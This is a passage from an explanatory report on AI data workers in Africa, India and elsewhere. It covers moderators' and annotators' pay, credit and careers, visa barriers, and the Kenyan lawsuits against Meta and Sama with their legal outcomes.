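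African moderators face a similar problem with higher stakes. Companies hire them for their knowledge of a language and region but discourage them from using much of it. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* cites research by Abdelkadir and colleagues (2025) on moderators who had to apply guidelines designed for English-speaking Western countries. The guidelines did not account for local political and linguistic conditions. A phrase that sounds harmless in translation can be a threat to a particular ethnic group, and a moderator who recognises the threat may have no rule that lets her remove the post.

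But people with local knowledge don't always agree. Munir and colleagues cite research from conflict zones in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71%, and argue that local experts need to discuss such cases. Companies that give moderators more authority will also need a way to settle disputes among them, and discussion takes far longer than the about 50 seconds Facebook's moderators in Nairobi had for each video.

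### How graduates come to do "unskilled" work

A client can make a difficult judgement look simple by dividing it into small tasks and writing a rule for each. The finished label shows little of what the worker had to know, and the vendor can advertise the job as requiring few qualifications. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* observes that vendors nevertheless hire university graduates for such work, and concludes that companies move the work abroad to cut wages, not because it requires little skill.

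A worker's degree does not prove that the job is skilled. An oil engineer who outlines cars in images is using very little of her training. The argument that the work is skilled is stronger for moderators, who have to combine knowledge of language, politics and company policy under time pressure. The study also recommends that employers recognise mental resilience as a professional skill. That could justify higher pay, but it could also encourage employers to select people who tolerate distress instead of reducing workers' exposure to it.

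Not all data workers are graduates. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 people connected with platform work in Bangladesh, only eight of whom had degrees. They learned by renting computers in internet cafes, following video tutorials in unfamiliar languages and asking for help in chat groups. Such workers can be highly competent and still have no certificate to show an employer. Munir and colleagues similarly criticise AI research for often recognising formal credentials but ignoring what people know from experience, such as how an insult about a disability sounds to someone who has one.

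### Credit in papers, job titles and portfolios

Researchers often publish results based on annotators' work while saying little about the annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 annotation tasks. Researchers reported how they had recruited annotators for about 90% of the tasks, but described annotators' training for only 19% and their language proficiency for 24%. They released the annotation guidelines for 34%.

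Reporting on annotation has improved since 2018, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. They used an AI model to extract the information from papers selected by keyword. The keyword selection favoured papers that emphasise annotation, so reporting in the whole field may be worse. Researchers may also have taken steps they didn't report, such as training annotators carefully.

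Better documentation would help readers judge the labels, but it would not necessarily give individual workers credit, since a paper can describe "five native speakers" in detail without naming them. Credit lists for AI models could include data workers, as OpenAI's list for GPT-5 already includes marketing and design staff alongside researchers. Names would have to be optional because many moderators fear reprisals. For a project like ImageNet, with tens of thousands of labellers, a certificate describing each person's work would probably be more useful to them than a place on a very long list.

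Many workers can't claim credit even in private. Rahman and Sultana report that clients and platforms made workers in Bangladesh sign confidentiality agreements, barred them from showing finished work in their portfolios, and sometimes threatened legal action if they claimed authorship. Only 15 of the 34 participants did annotation, and many worked in design or web development, so it is unclear how often this happens to annotators. Job titles can also hide experience, since a moderator whose contract calls her a "customer service representative" will find it harder to prove to another employer that she has done moderation.

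### Annotation workshops and research by data workers

In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) tried to let annotators help write the categories. Between December 2024 and October 2025, they brought together 79 people from 35 countries to label news reports about the killing of women and other gender-related violence. The researchers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices, and participants revised it as they worked. For example, participants added using the passive voice to excuse an attacker as a bad practice. They also persuaded the researchers to include photographs as well as text.

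Gao and colleagues had hoped for one list that would work everywhere, but this proved impractical. The sensational English phrase "passionate outburst" became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a term long used to excuse the murders it describes. Participants also disagreed about whether articles should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers then held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, could agree on a working list, which the researchers call a "tactical consensus". This was harder for the English speakers, who came from countries as different as Nepal and Kenya.

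Participants received $60 for taking part in a later workshop and its preparatory meeting, or $100 if they led a discussion. Twenty-eight people then labelled articles on their own for $40, plus up to $150 more if they did more work. The researchers thanked all the participants by name in the paper, but they set the pay themselves, and some payments arrived late.

The 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total if each person's work is counted separately, while ImageNet has 14 million pictures. Most participants were activists, journalists or researchers who shared the project's feminist aims, so they had more in common than a typical group of outsourced workers. The project shows that annotators can improve categories when they have the time and authority. It was not designed to test whether a company could do the same with thousands of workers and a deadline.

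The Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli helped to create, gives workers control over research about their jobs, but not over the labels themselves. Its website has investigations by 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany, who choose their own questions and formats, including comics, films, podcasts and reports. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan whose work on Appen many journalists have described, made her own animation about it. Roukaya al-Hammada wrote about Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon. Kauna Malgwi, a clinical psychologist who used to moderate Facebook posts, designed a mental health programme for data workers.

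These workers appear as authors under their own names, which is rare in this industry. They can also ask colleagues questions that an outside researcher might not think of. But 19 people can't represent the whole workforce, and the project has no power over the companies they write about, so a client that reads Fuentes's account of her working day can keep sending her the same instructions.

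## Promotion, expert work and migration as ways up

Annotators who cannot change a client's instructions may still hope to move into a job writing them. Some aim for promotion, while others look for better-paid expert tasks, a job abroad or a research post at home. People from lower-income countries have reached the top of the field, but mostly through universities rather than data work.

### Careers after annotation

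Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India about their jobs and plans. They also spoke to 10 people who managed annotation and 12 who relied on the results. All the annotators had a degree in engineering or technology, and more than half had expected the job to lead to an engineering post in AI.

Employers encouraged that belief by advertising annotation as part of the AI boom and often asking applicants to write short programs in languages such as C. None of the 25 needed to write code on the job. A manager in Kenya said a degree requirement was a quick way to find people who could read English, use a computer and understand a technical task.

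Only one of the 25 moved into data science, thanks to online courses. The Kenyan manager guessed that about 10% of annotators could move into technical jobs, but Wang and colleagues suspect the true share is lower. Annotators learn a client's rules and the quirks of its labelling software, while engineers need programming and statistics, which the companies' training barely covered. Long days and unpaid overtime also left annotators little time to study.

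Of the 25 workers, 22 had moved up once within annotation, typically to checking other people's labels after about six months, but only two had risen above senior quality control. The first promotion is probably less common than these numbers suggest, because the researchers deliberately looked for people at different levels of seniority. A team needs only one checker for every four or five annotators, so most annotators can't become checkers unless the company is growing fast or their colleagues leave. *Making Data Work Count* describes a similar promotion ladder at two other Indian centres, where some projects had hundreds of annotators.

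Managers told Wang and colleagues that annotators usually stayed for 12 to 18 months. One annotator said that none of her employers had given her an annual raise and that her pay rose only when she was promoted. Another said companies preferred beginners because they were cheaper, and hired experienced people only for short projects. Experience could therefore make the next job harder to get. At one manager's company, annotators employed directly in the United States had stayed for more than three years, while those supplied by vendors kept changing. The work was presumably as repetitive for both groups, so the type of contract may explain part of the turnover.

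Most of the 25 workers interviewed labelled images for self-driving cars. The interviews took place during the pandemic, when about a third of the workers had lost a job. More recent accounts from Kenya are no more encouraging. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes recruiters who present the work in Nairobi's slums as a prestigious technology job. Andrew, who has worked in the industry for years, said he could lose his job any day and the company would replace him at the same low pay. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* describes Edwin, who has experience of many kinds of project, but the market is so crowded that jobs are hard to find.

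No study has followed a large group of annotators long enough to show where they end up. The randomised trial of Sama's jobs gives some reason for optimism, since people who had left the company still earned more than the control group. Data work can therefore lead to a better job outside AI research and engineering. James Oyange, a former Appen freelancer who appears in allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0* (2026), started with data entry and moved on to transcription and translation for AI systems at $2 an hour. He is now a data protection officer in Nairobi.

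### How firms recruit professionals

Expert data work requires professional or academic knowledge, and several American start-ups now specialise in selling such work. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), investors valued Surge AI at $25 billion, Mercor at $10 billion and Turing at $2.2 billion. Turing began by matching software engineers around the world with American companies. Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors, osteopaths and cooks.

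The job in Mercor's advert *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is open to people who are studying for a master's degree or recently did so, and to people with a bachelor's degree from "a prestigious institution" and two to three years' experience. Applicants send a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid test. Those who pass become independent contractors for 10 to 20 hours a week, and Mercor can end the project early.

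The advert doesn't define "prestigious". A recruiter in San Francisco is more likely to have heard of the Indian Institutes of Technology than of a good regional college in India or Kenya. The Mac is another obstacle in countries where a computer can cost several months' pay.

The table compares some pay rates from 2026. The figure for lawyers comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the next two come from Mercor's adverts, including *India Domestic Tax Specialist*. The median comes from *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) on AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board.

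| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | $400 | Qualification as an attorney |
| Indian domestic tax | $55–80 | Residence in India and at least five years' experience |
| General research and writing | $50–60 | Degree, experience and a Mac |
| All jobs with a stated rate | $50 (median) | Varies |

These offers don't show how much work people get. Mercor gives an average contracted rate of $90 an hour, and says in a recruitment notice that more than 30,000 experts together earn over $3 million a day. That is about $100 each, or little more than an hour's work a day at the average rate. Some people no doubt work full-time while others get almost nothing.

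For professionals, the hourly rate can still be attractive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses data on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists at micro1, another such platform. In all four fields, they earned more per hour from AI tasks than from their main jobs. This premium varied widely within each profession, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.38, where 0 means everyone gains equally and 1 means one person gains everything.

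The premium depends on what each person earned before. An Indian doctor could double her usual hourly income and still earn less than an American doctor on the same project. The premium also excludes unpaid time, such as the training and meetings that Outlier workers described to AlgorithmWatch. In *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and monitored"), Ciraolo (2026) reports similar accusations that Outlier attracts people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work.

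### Which countries can get expert work

Many remote AI training jobs are open only to people in certain countries. Of the 4,968 AI training jobs that AITraining.jobs listed on December 5, 2026, 96% were remote, but only 18%, or about 900, were open worldwide. Yang (2026) notes in *An AI job boom?* that workers in China can't use American platforms at all.

Whether pay depends on where a worker lives varies by platform and job. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, lists location among the factors that affect pay and puts the average for AI trainers at about $31 an hour. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier pays according to what is customary in each country, which is why few people want the Indian accounts that traders offer for sale.

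Location still leaves much of the variation in pay unexplained. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, reports that Surge AI advertises a median of $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, 25 times as much as Welo Data, partly because the two hire in different countries. Among jobs open to Americans, the best-paying platform in these fields advertises 12.5 times as much as the worst-paying. Across all kinds of work, the typical gap between the best- and worst-paying platforms is at least as wide for jobs open to Americans as for all jobs. Finding the right platform can therefore matter as much as living in the right country, but a worker in Nairobi has fewer platforms to choose from.

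The advert for Indian tax specialists shows that people in a lower-income country can command high rates when AI developers need local knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Rampreet, the Indian graduate who checked mathematical answers for Mercor, had a skill that is available almost everywhere, and by the figures in OVR News, he earned less in a month than Mercor had advertised for three hours of work.

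Workers' pay can still depend on where they live even when a project relies on their local knowledge. The Nigerian annotators in *GENDIS* had backgrounds in computer science, business and marketing, and medicine and global health. The work required their knowledge of Nigeria, but their pay depended partly on their country. *GENDIS* was a small academic project that did not require medical or technical expertise, but it shows that professionals in poorer countries do some data work at rates based partly on location.

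Some companies now buy more complicated work from countries in the Global South. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a computer, recruited its annotators through a vendor. Of these annotators, 56% were in India, 24% in Nigeria and the rest in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The vendor wanted people with coding experience for the technical tasks, and 55% of that group had a bachelor's degree in engineering, as did 40% of the non-technical group. Graduates may now check how an AI agent uses software instead of outlining cars in images, which is more interesting work, but they are still employed through a vendor.

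Being eligible for a platform doesn't guarantee work. A reporting project for the Pulitzer Center analysed thousands of adverts from Mindrift, a platform owned by the Dutch company Nebius. It concluded that Mindrift recruits far more people than it has work for, so that it looks large to potential clients. Tasneem (a pseudonym), a South African who had worked there for over a year, told the Pulitzer Center that she starts her day by logging on and hoping for tasks.

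Careers inside these companies are mostly in rich countries. Mercor requires its own staff to work in San Francisco, New York or London five days a week, even though its contractors can live elsewhere. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, the company plans to open an office in Asia next year, mainly to win clients there, including Chinese AI developers. The office might create some sales and management jobs for people in the region.

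### Who loses simple tasks to automation

AI is reducing simple data work for some people, though nobody has measured by how much. All ten data workers Yang interviewed in China and Australia said they were getting less work as AI advanced. The remaining tasks were harder and took longer. allAfrica lists transcription, data entry and basic customer service among the jobs in Kenya most exposed to automation.

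Simple labelling has not disappeared. Most of Yang's interviewees still did general tasks such as drawing rectangles around objects, often for six Australian dollars a day or less. Some companies in her study tried to keep experienced labellers and recruited disabled people through local governments because these workers were less likely to quit. The companies would have little reason to do this if software could already do the work. In Venezuela, data work became scarce partly because platforms moved elsewhere and more people competed for it.

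The loss probably does the most harm to people who depend on routine tasks from open platforms and have no profession to fall back on. New expert tasks don't replace this income. Yang found that people in rich countries with a doctorate or equivalent qualification could earn 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour on rare specialised tasks. An annotator with three years' experience outlining pedestrians can't apply for these tasks, or for a job that requires five years in tax law. Platforms recruit experts from the professions, so annotators are seldom promoted to expert work.

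Expert work may not last either, because companies pay experts to teach models what they know and need fewer of them once a model has learned it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals and recent graduates who take this work because they can't find a regular job, and argues that even the best qualified are easy to replace. But a doctor who loses such a contract can usually go back to treating patients, while an annotator who loses work may have few other sources of income.

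### Work visas for engineers

Emigration has been a more reliable way to the top of the field than data work. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar earned their first degrees in India, then studied at the University of Southern California. In 2017, as researchers at Google, they helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots. Fei-Fei Li, who was born in China and moved to the United States as a teenager, led the creation of the ImageNet dataset. American laboratories employ many other senior researchers from India and China.

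The main American visa for skilled employees is the H-1B. An employer has to sponsor the worker and enter a lottery for 85,000 new visas a year. Indian citizens receive about 70% of all approvals, including renewals. In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for a worker outside the country, up from a few thousand dollars. The order was for one year and could be extended.

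A fee of this size affects junior engineers much more than star researchers. It adds two thirds to the first year's salary cost for an engineer earning $150,000, but only a tenth for a researcher earning $1 million, which a rich laboratory can easily afford. A start-up that wants to hire a promising graduate from Lagos or Bangalore will probably look for someone already in the United States instead, or let the graduate work remotely.

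From February 2026, the lottery also favoured better-paid jobs. Applicants in the top wage band for their occupation and area got four entries, and those in the lowest got one. Most people start their careers in the lower bands, including some who later become leading researchers.

Officials exempted students who were already in the United States and switched directly to an H-1B. This kept open the route that Vaswani and Parmar took when they came as students, but it requires admission to an American university and a student visa. Doctoral students in computing usually receive a stipend, while master's students often pay tens of thousands of dollars, which a family in Karur or Nairobi that depends on an annotator's wages could hardly afford.

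Migrants who reach the United States still face barriers. American law limits each country's share of most employment-based green cards, so Indian engineers can wait decades for one and usually need an employer to sponsor them in the meantime. They also can't easily freelance. Mercor's *Student* advert for India, for example, excludes people on H-1B visas and recent graduates on the extended work permit for science and engineering.

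Other countries may gain from these restrictions. In October 2025, China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates that does not require an employer's sponsorship. It could help some engineers from lower-income countries, although many would first have to learn Chinese.

### Visa refusals and conferences

Researchers who stay in their home countries still need to travel to conferences, where they meet future employers, supervisors and co-authors, often in conversations that a video call can't replace. When NeurIPS was held in Montreal in 2018, the organisers of a workshop by Black in AI, a network of Black researchers, said that visa problems had kept out about 100 people. Canada refused further visas for the 2019 meeting in Vancouver, but reversed some of those decisions after publicity.

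US visa rules have since become stricter for several countries that supply data work. In June 2025, the United States stopped issuing visitor and student visas to most Venezuelans, and extended this policy to Nigerians in January 2026. A Nigerian researcher could then lose the chance to present an accepted paper in person at an American conference, and a student could lose a place on a doctoral programme.

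Organisers have responded by holding some conferences in the Global South. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's largest, met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023 and in Rio de Janeiro in 2026. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because of visa problems. Rwanda issues visas on arrival to all nationalities, so the Kigali meeting removed the risk of refusal for most Africans, though many still had to find the money for flights and fees.

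### AI offices and research communities in India and Africa

Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Bangalore in 2005, and Google opened one there in 2019. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan all worked at Google's laboratory when they published their study of annotators. Bangalore has both researchers who can influence how a large company approaches data work and firms that sell that work, but the study gives little sign that people move between the laboratories and the firms.

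OpenAI and Anthropic have more recently opened offices in India, which is a large market for their chatbots. Offices that serve customers create well-paid jobs in sales, policy and engineering. These jobs help Indian graduates join a leading company without emigrating, but a team in California can still decide what the next model should learn.

In Africa, IBM opened a laboratory in Nairobi in 2013 and Google opened one in Accra, Ghana, in 2019. Successful companies have also started on the continent. Karim Beguir and Zohra Slim founded the AI company InstaDeep in Tunis in 2014, and it grew to have several African offices. It moved its headquarters to London, and the German drug company BioNTech bought it in 2023. InstaDeep gave African engineers advanced work at home, although the final decisions are now made in Europe.

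Researchers have also built their own networks, such as the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly meeting for teaching and research that began in Johannesburg in 2017 and has since moved between African cities. Its founders included Shakir Mohamed, a South African researcher at DeepMind in London, so emigration can benefit people at home when those who leave stay involved. The Indaba also supports local events in dozens of countries, which reach students who can't afford to travel.

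Masakhane, a volunteer network founded in 2019, builds language technology for African languages. In 2020, its members published a paper with datasets and translation systems for more than 30 languages. Some of the paper's dozens of authors had no formal training in the field, including translators and other speakers of the languages, whose skills were similar to those vendors buy from annotators. Masakhane contributors can show a published paper to an employer or a university, but Rahman and Sultana found that clients of commercial projects often barred workers from showing their work.

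Volunteering takes time, however, and someone who works ten hours a day for a vendor has little to spare. A good degree and savings also make it much easier to join such a network. Paid research assistantships could widen access, especially if employers treated annotation experience as a qualification.

Governments have put more effort into training. Kenya's government told allAfrica that it had taught digital skills to more than 1.8 million young people. It also reported more than 300,000 new digital jobs in 2025, but only 19,650 were in business process outsourcing (BPO). The total includes jobs from marketing to data labelling. In the Nairobi trial, Sama's training brought no clear gain without a job referral, so more courses may do little for young Kenyans until employers create more skilled posts.

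## Who is legally responsible and what organised workers have won

Training courses do not help a moderator who is already ill from the job or whose employer has dismissed her. She can sue, but her contract is with a vendor that may have little money. The lead firm that set the rules is usually in another country and says it never employed her.

### Why it is hard to sue a foreign lead firm

The first obstacle to holding Meta legally responsible for Facebook's moderators in Nairobi is that they signed contracts with Sama, which told the court that it was their employer. Meta argued that a court can't hold it to a contract it never signed. The moderators therefore have to show that Meta acted as their employer in practice, for example by supervising them through its software. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, relies partly on a 2005 Kenyan decision that she says makes a company liable when outsourced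 work it assigns and supervises harms someone.

Workers also have to show that the court has jurisdiction, or legal authority, over a foreign company. Meta's parent company is based in California and the subsidiary in the case is in Ireland, so the moderators needed the court's permission to deliver legal papers abroad. Meta said it did no business in Kenya and that the country's constitution didn't apply to it. Mutemi replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital service tax.

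Workers rarely have a copy of the contract between the vendor and its client, which would show who controlled what. Some don't even have a copy of their own contract. Moderators in Kenya who came from other African countries also risked losing their right to stay along with their jobs, long before a trial.

### The two petitions against Meta

Daniel Motaung, the South African moderator whom Sama dismissed in 2019, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's labour court in May 2022 on behalf of himself and other moderators. His allegations include human trafficking, poor working conditions and union busting.

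In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to drop Meta from the case. Nothias (2026), in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, writes that Meta's extensive operations in Kenya partly persuaded the judge. But in the passages that the Court of Appeal later quoted, Gakeri reasoned more narrowly that Motaung had not obtained permission to serve Meta abroad and that it was fair to give him the chance. Gakeri granted that permission in January 2024.

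Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, after Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. They called the redundancies a sham and a punishment for Motaung's case, and said that Majorel, the vendor taking over the work, had refused to consider them for jobs. According to Muthoni, they also alleged that they earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in other countries got $18 to $20. Sama replied that it was abolishing every moderation job, so it did not need to choose whom to dismiss. Majorel said it alone decided whom to hire.

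That June, Justice Byram Ongaya granted most of the moderators' requests for temporary orders until the trial. He found that Meta was their principal employer and Sama merely its agent. Meta owned the work, provided the software, set the rules, measured performance and used those measurements to determine pay. Sama recruited and trained the moderators and provided office space. Ongaya stopped the redundancies, extended expiring contracts and ordered proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". He also barred Meta from moving the work to Majorel unless it kept the existing moderators on.

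The orders proved hard to enforce. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* accused Sama and Meta of ignoring the orders. In December 2023, another judge declined to find Meta in contempt but gave the moderators 45 days to amend their application (Malalo and Holland, 2023, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*).

In August 2023, the two sides agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, but the talks collapsed in October. Mutemi said the companies kept asking for more time and then refused to accept responsibility.

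### Two appeal judgments on the same day

On September 20, 2024, the same three judges of the Court of Appeal issued two judgments, one for the moderators and one against them.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction. It held that a trial court has to hear evidence before deciding whether Meta does business in Kenya or employed the moderators. Both cases could therefore continue with Meta as a defendant.

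The other judgment, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety". The judges said he had written what amounted to a final judgment before hearing both sides. The moderators lost the finding that Meta was their principal employer, along with the orders on jobs, contracts and medical care. The British campaign group Foxglove, which supports the moderators, had called Ongaya's ruling their most important win.

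The moderators have won the right to argue that Meta employed them, but no Kenyan ruling now in force establishes that it did. Muthoni (2024) covered both outcomes in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, but many accounts mention only the first, and some still cite the finding that Meta was the principal employer as if it stood.

### How many people are suing, and for how much

Reports put the number of claimants in the second case at between 43 and 187. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* ("Opaque deals between Nairobi and big tech"), give 43, which is the number who first filed; others joined a month later. eNCA's *Sacked Kenya moderators say mediation with Meta collapses* gives 184, AP gives 185, and TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* gives 187.

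The best-supported figure is 184, which is the 187 parties in the title of Sama's appeal (Meta "& 186 others") minus Majorel and the two Meta companies. The court's account is not quite consistent, however, because the court also says that 133 people joined the original 43, which makes 176.

AP and TechCabal also say the moderators want $1.6 billion. Nothias attributes that demand to a separate case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, accuse Facebook of spreading hatred during Ethiopia's civil war and seek a fund of that size for victims. Nothias's account is much more plausible, because $1.6 billion would be almost $9 million for each of the 184 moderators. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators were seeking one million Kenyan shillings each (about $7,700), which comes to around $1.4 million in total.

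### Where the cases stand in late 2026

Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both moderators' cases on February 12, 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April, the court, which was now hearing the two petitions together, ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided whether Meta owes the moderators anything.

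The case about Ethiopia has also moved slowly. One of the people suing, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after Facebook posts attacked him. The High Court accepted jurisdiction in April 2025, and the case was due back in court on November 12, 2026 (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The outcome could affect moderators, since the petitioners want Facebook to employ enough people who understand local languages and politics.

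The 30 former Sama workers who sued in August 2026 also want the court to declare their confidentiality agreements void. One of them says he received the agreement only after he protested about having to label sexual material. Others filed an exit form that barred them from discussing the work for five years. A ruling in their favour could help many other data workers who have signed similar agreements.

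Sama's liquidation makes Meta's role in all these cases more important, since a judgment against Sama alone may now be worth little. Kenyan insolvency law gives unpaid wages some priority over other debts, but compensation for psychological harm would probably rank with ordinary creditors' claims. When a company closes, its staff may also scatter and its records may disappear. Motaung's lawyers warned in 2023 that he could lose his witnesses, and said his request to preserve evidence had waited a year for a hearing.

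### Facebook's settlement with American moderators

Moderators in the United States reached a settlement much sooner. Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts in California through a staffing company, sued Facebook in 2018, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the claims of about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, without admitting wrongdoing.

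Everyone in the group was entitled to at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000. The average was about $4,600 before legal fees. Facebook also promised changes such as weekly access to counsellors and tools that muted videos.

These moderators worked for vendors too, so outsourcing alone can't explain the difference. Scola sued in Facebook's home state, where the company could hardly deny the court's authority. Her lawyers did not have to prove that Facebook was the employer, because they argued that it was responsible for keeping control over how the vendors' staff worked. They could also bring one claim on behalf of thousands of people.

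The Kenyan moderators' claim of $7,700 each is above the average payment in the American settlement but far below the maximum. Meta could easily afford it, and may be more worried about a precedent, because moderators who work for its vendors in other countries could cite a Kenyan judgment. The American settlement set no such precedent because it ended the case before any court decided who was responsible.

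Moderators in Ireland began suing Facebook in 2019, although the Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* describes the moderators' later lawsuit in Kenya as the first known court challenge outside the United States.

### How workers used European law to get their records

Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, tried a different way to get evidence. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Five members of the African Content Moderators Union used this right to request their employment records. Two in Nigeria wrote to Sama, which had an office in the Netherlands, and three in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, the French company that had bought Majorel.

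The workers first listed the data they knew their employer had collected. They then asked the company to confirm that it held data about them, requested specific records and sent up to three reminders. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, although the GDPR normally gives companies one month to respond, or three in complex cases.

Four of the five obtained a contract or a letter of appointment. The two former Sama workers also got their confidentiality agreements, though one copy at first lacked a page with eight of the 17 clauses. Teleperformance made workers use an online form that didn't let them request everything at once, and it sent one of them a broken link. It also said it had deleted attendance records and performance reviews.

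The documents support several complaints that had relied on workers' accounts. Teleperformance's papers described two of the workers as customer service representatives, though both had moderated content. Their basic pay was 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month. Sama extended one worker's contract by a single week. Its confidentiality agreements lasted for five years after the job ended and covered information about employees, which could include working hours and performance targets.

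The method has limits. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the GDPR applies whenever personal data flows into or out of the EU. The regulation's test is narrower, and depends mainly on whether a company handles the data as part of the activities of an EU office. No court tested their argument, because both companies responded to the requests. A vendor with no EU office might refuse. Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act also gives people a right to see their data, and may work better against purely local firms. Neither law entitles workers to see the contract between the vendor and the lead firm, which would be the most useful document in the case against Meta.

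### What unions and associations have gained

More than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT formed the African Content Moderators Union in Nairobi in May 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination* reports that an established union, the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya, supported them.

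So far the new union has mainly gained evidence and publicity. Its officers have helped map the industry, survey former moderators and recover contracts. It has no known pay agreement with a vendor or a lead firm, and several of its officers lost their jobs. Tighanimine and colleagues attribute its limited success partly to short contracts and to vendors having less public reputation to protect than technology companies.

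Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which launched publicly in early 2025, is open to people who work through platforms. It had about 800 members later that year and campaigns for written contracts, fair pay and mental health care. Self-employed platform workers may not qualify to form a trade union under Kenyan law, so an association is easier to set up. But it has no employer to bargain with, and a platform can replace members who stop work.

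Workers elsewhere have won more definite concessions. In December 2022, after years of union complaints, Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union, an international federation, promising to respect its employees' right to organise. Unions had brought some of these complaints under a French law that makes large companies responsible for preventing abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers. In 2023, American raters of Google's AI answers won a raise.

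### International, European and Kenyan rules

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, decided in June 2025 to prepare a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. The 2025 draft covered both employees and self-employed people, whether they worked online or in jobs such as driving and delivery. It would therefore apply to people who work through sites like Remotasks, but probably not to most staff in outsourcing offices. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them and generally take effect a year after two countries have done so, so even after a successful vote the convention would not have been in force by the end of 2026.

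| Rule | Main target | Outsourcing employee in Nairobi | Platform worker in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO draft convention | Platforms in countries that ratify it | Mostly outside it | Covered if Kenya ratifies |
| EU platform work directive | Platforms whose workers are in the EU | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU supply-chain directive | Very large companies | Indirectly, through the lead firm | Indirectly, through the lead firm |
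| Kenyan outsourcing bill of 2024 | Outsourcing firms and their clients | Could sue only the vendor | Unclear |

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the platform work directive into national law. The directive makes it easier for workers to claim employee status, which could help data workers in France.

The EU's supply-chain directive reaches further because it requires companies to look for serious human rights abuses among their suppliers, including those outside Europe, and to try to stop them. But in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are large enough to be covered, but many AI start-ups that buy data work are not. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029. Lawmakers also dropped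 a common European rule on when victims can sue for damages, so a Kenyan worker's chances of winning damages would depend on each member state's law.

A bill that reached Kenya's Senate in late 2024 would have made outsourcing firms responsible for their workers' claims, so that workers could no longer sue the client company. After Sama's liquidation, such a rule would leave its former moderators with no solvent company to sue. Gathimba argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. Campaigners such as the Oversight Lab want tighter rules instead.

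### Do stronger rights drive the work away?

Governments have a reason to worry about losing contracts, because a client that can choose among a dozen countries may well avoid the one where workers can take it to court. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that Ongaya's orders had kept it from moderating content and forced it to dismiss more than 200 people in December 2023. Meta later had posts moderated in Accra, Ghana, and Sama blamed lawsuits for its closure.

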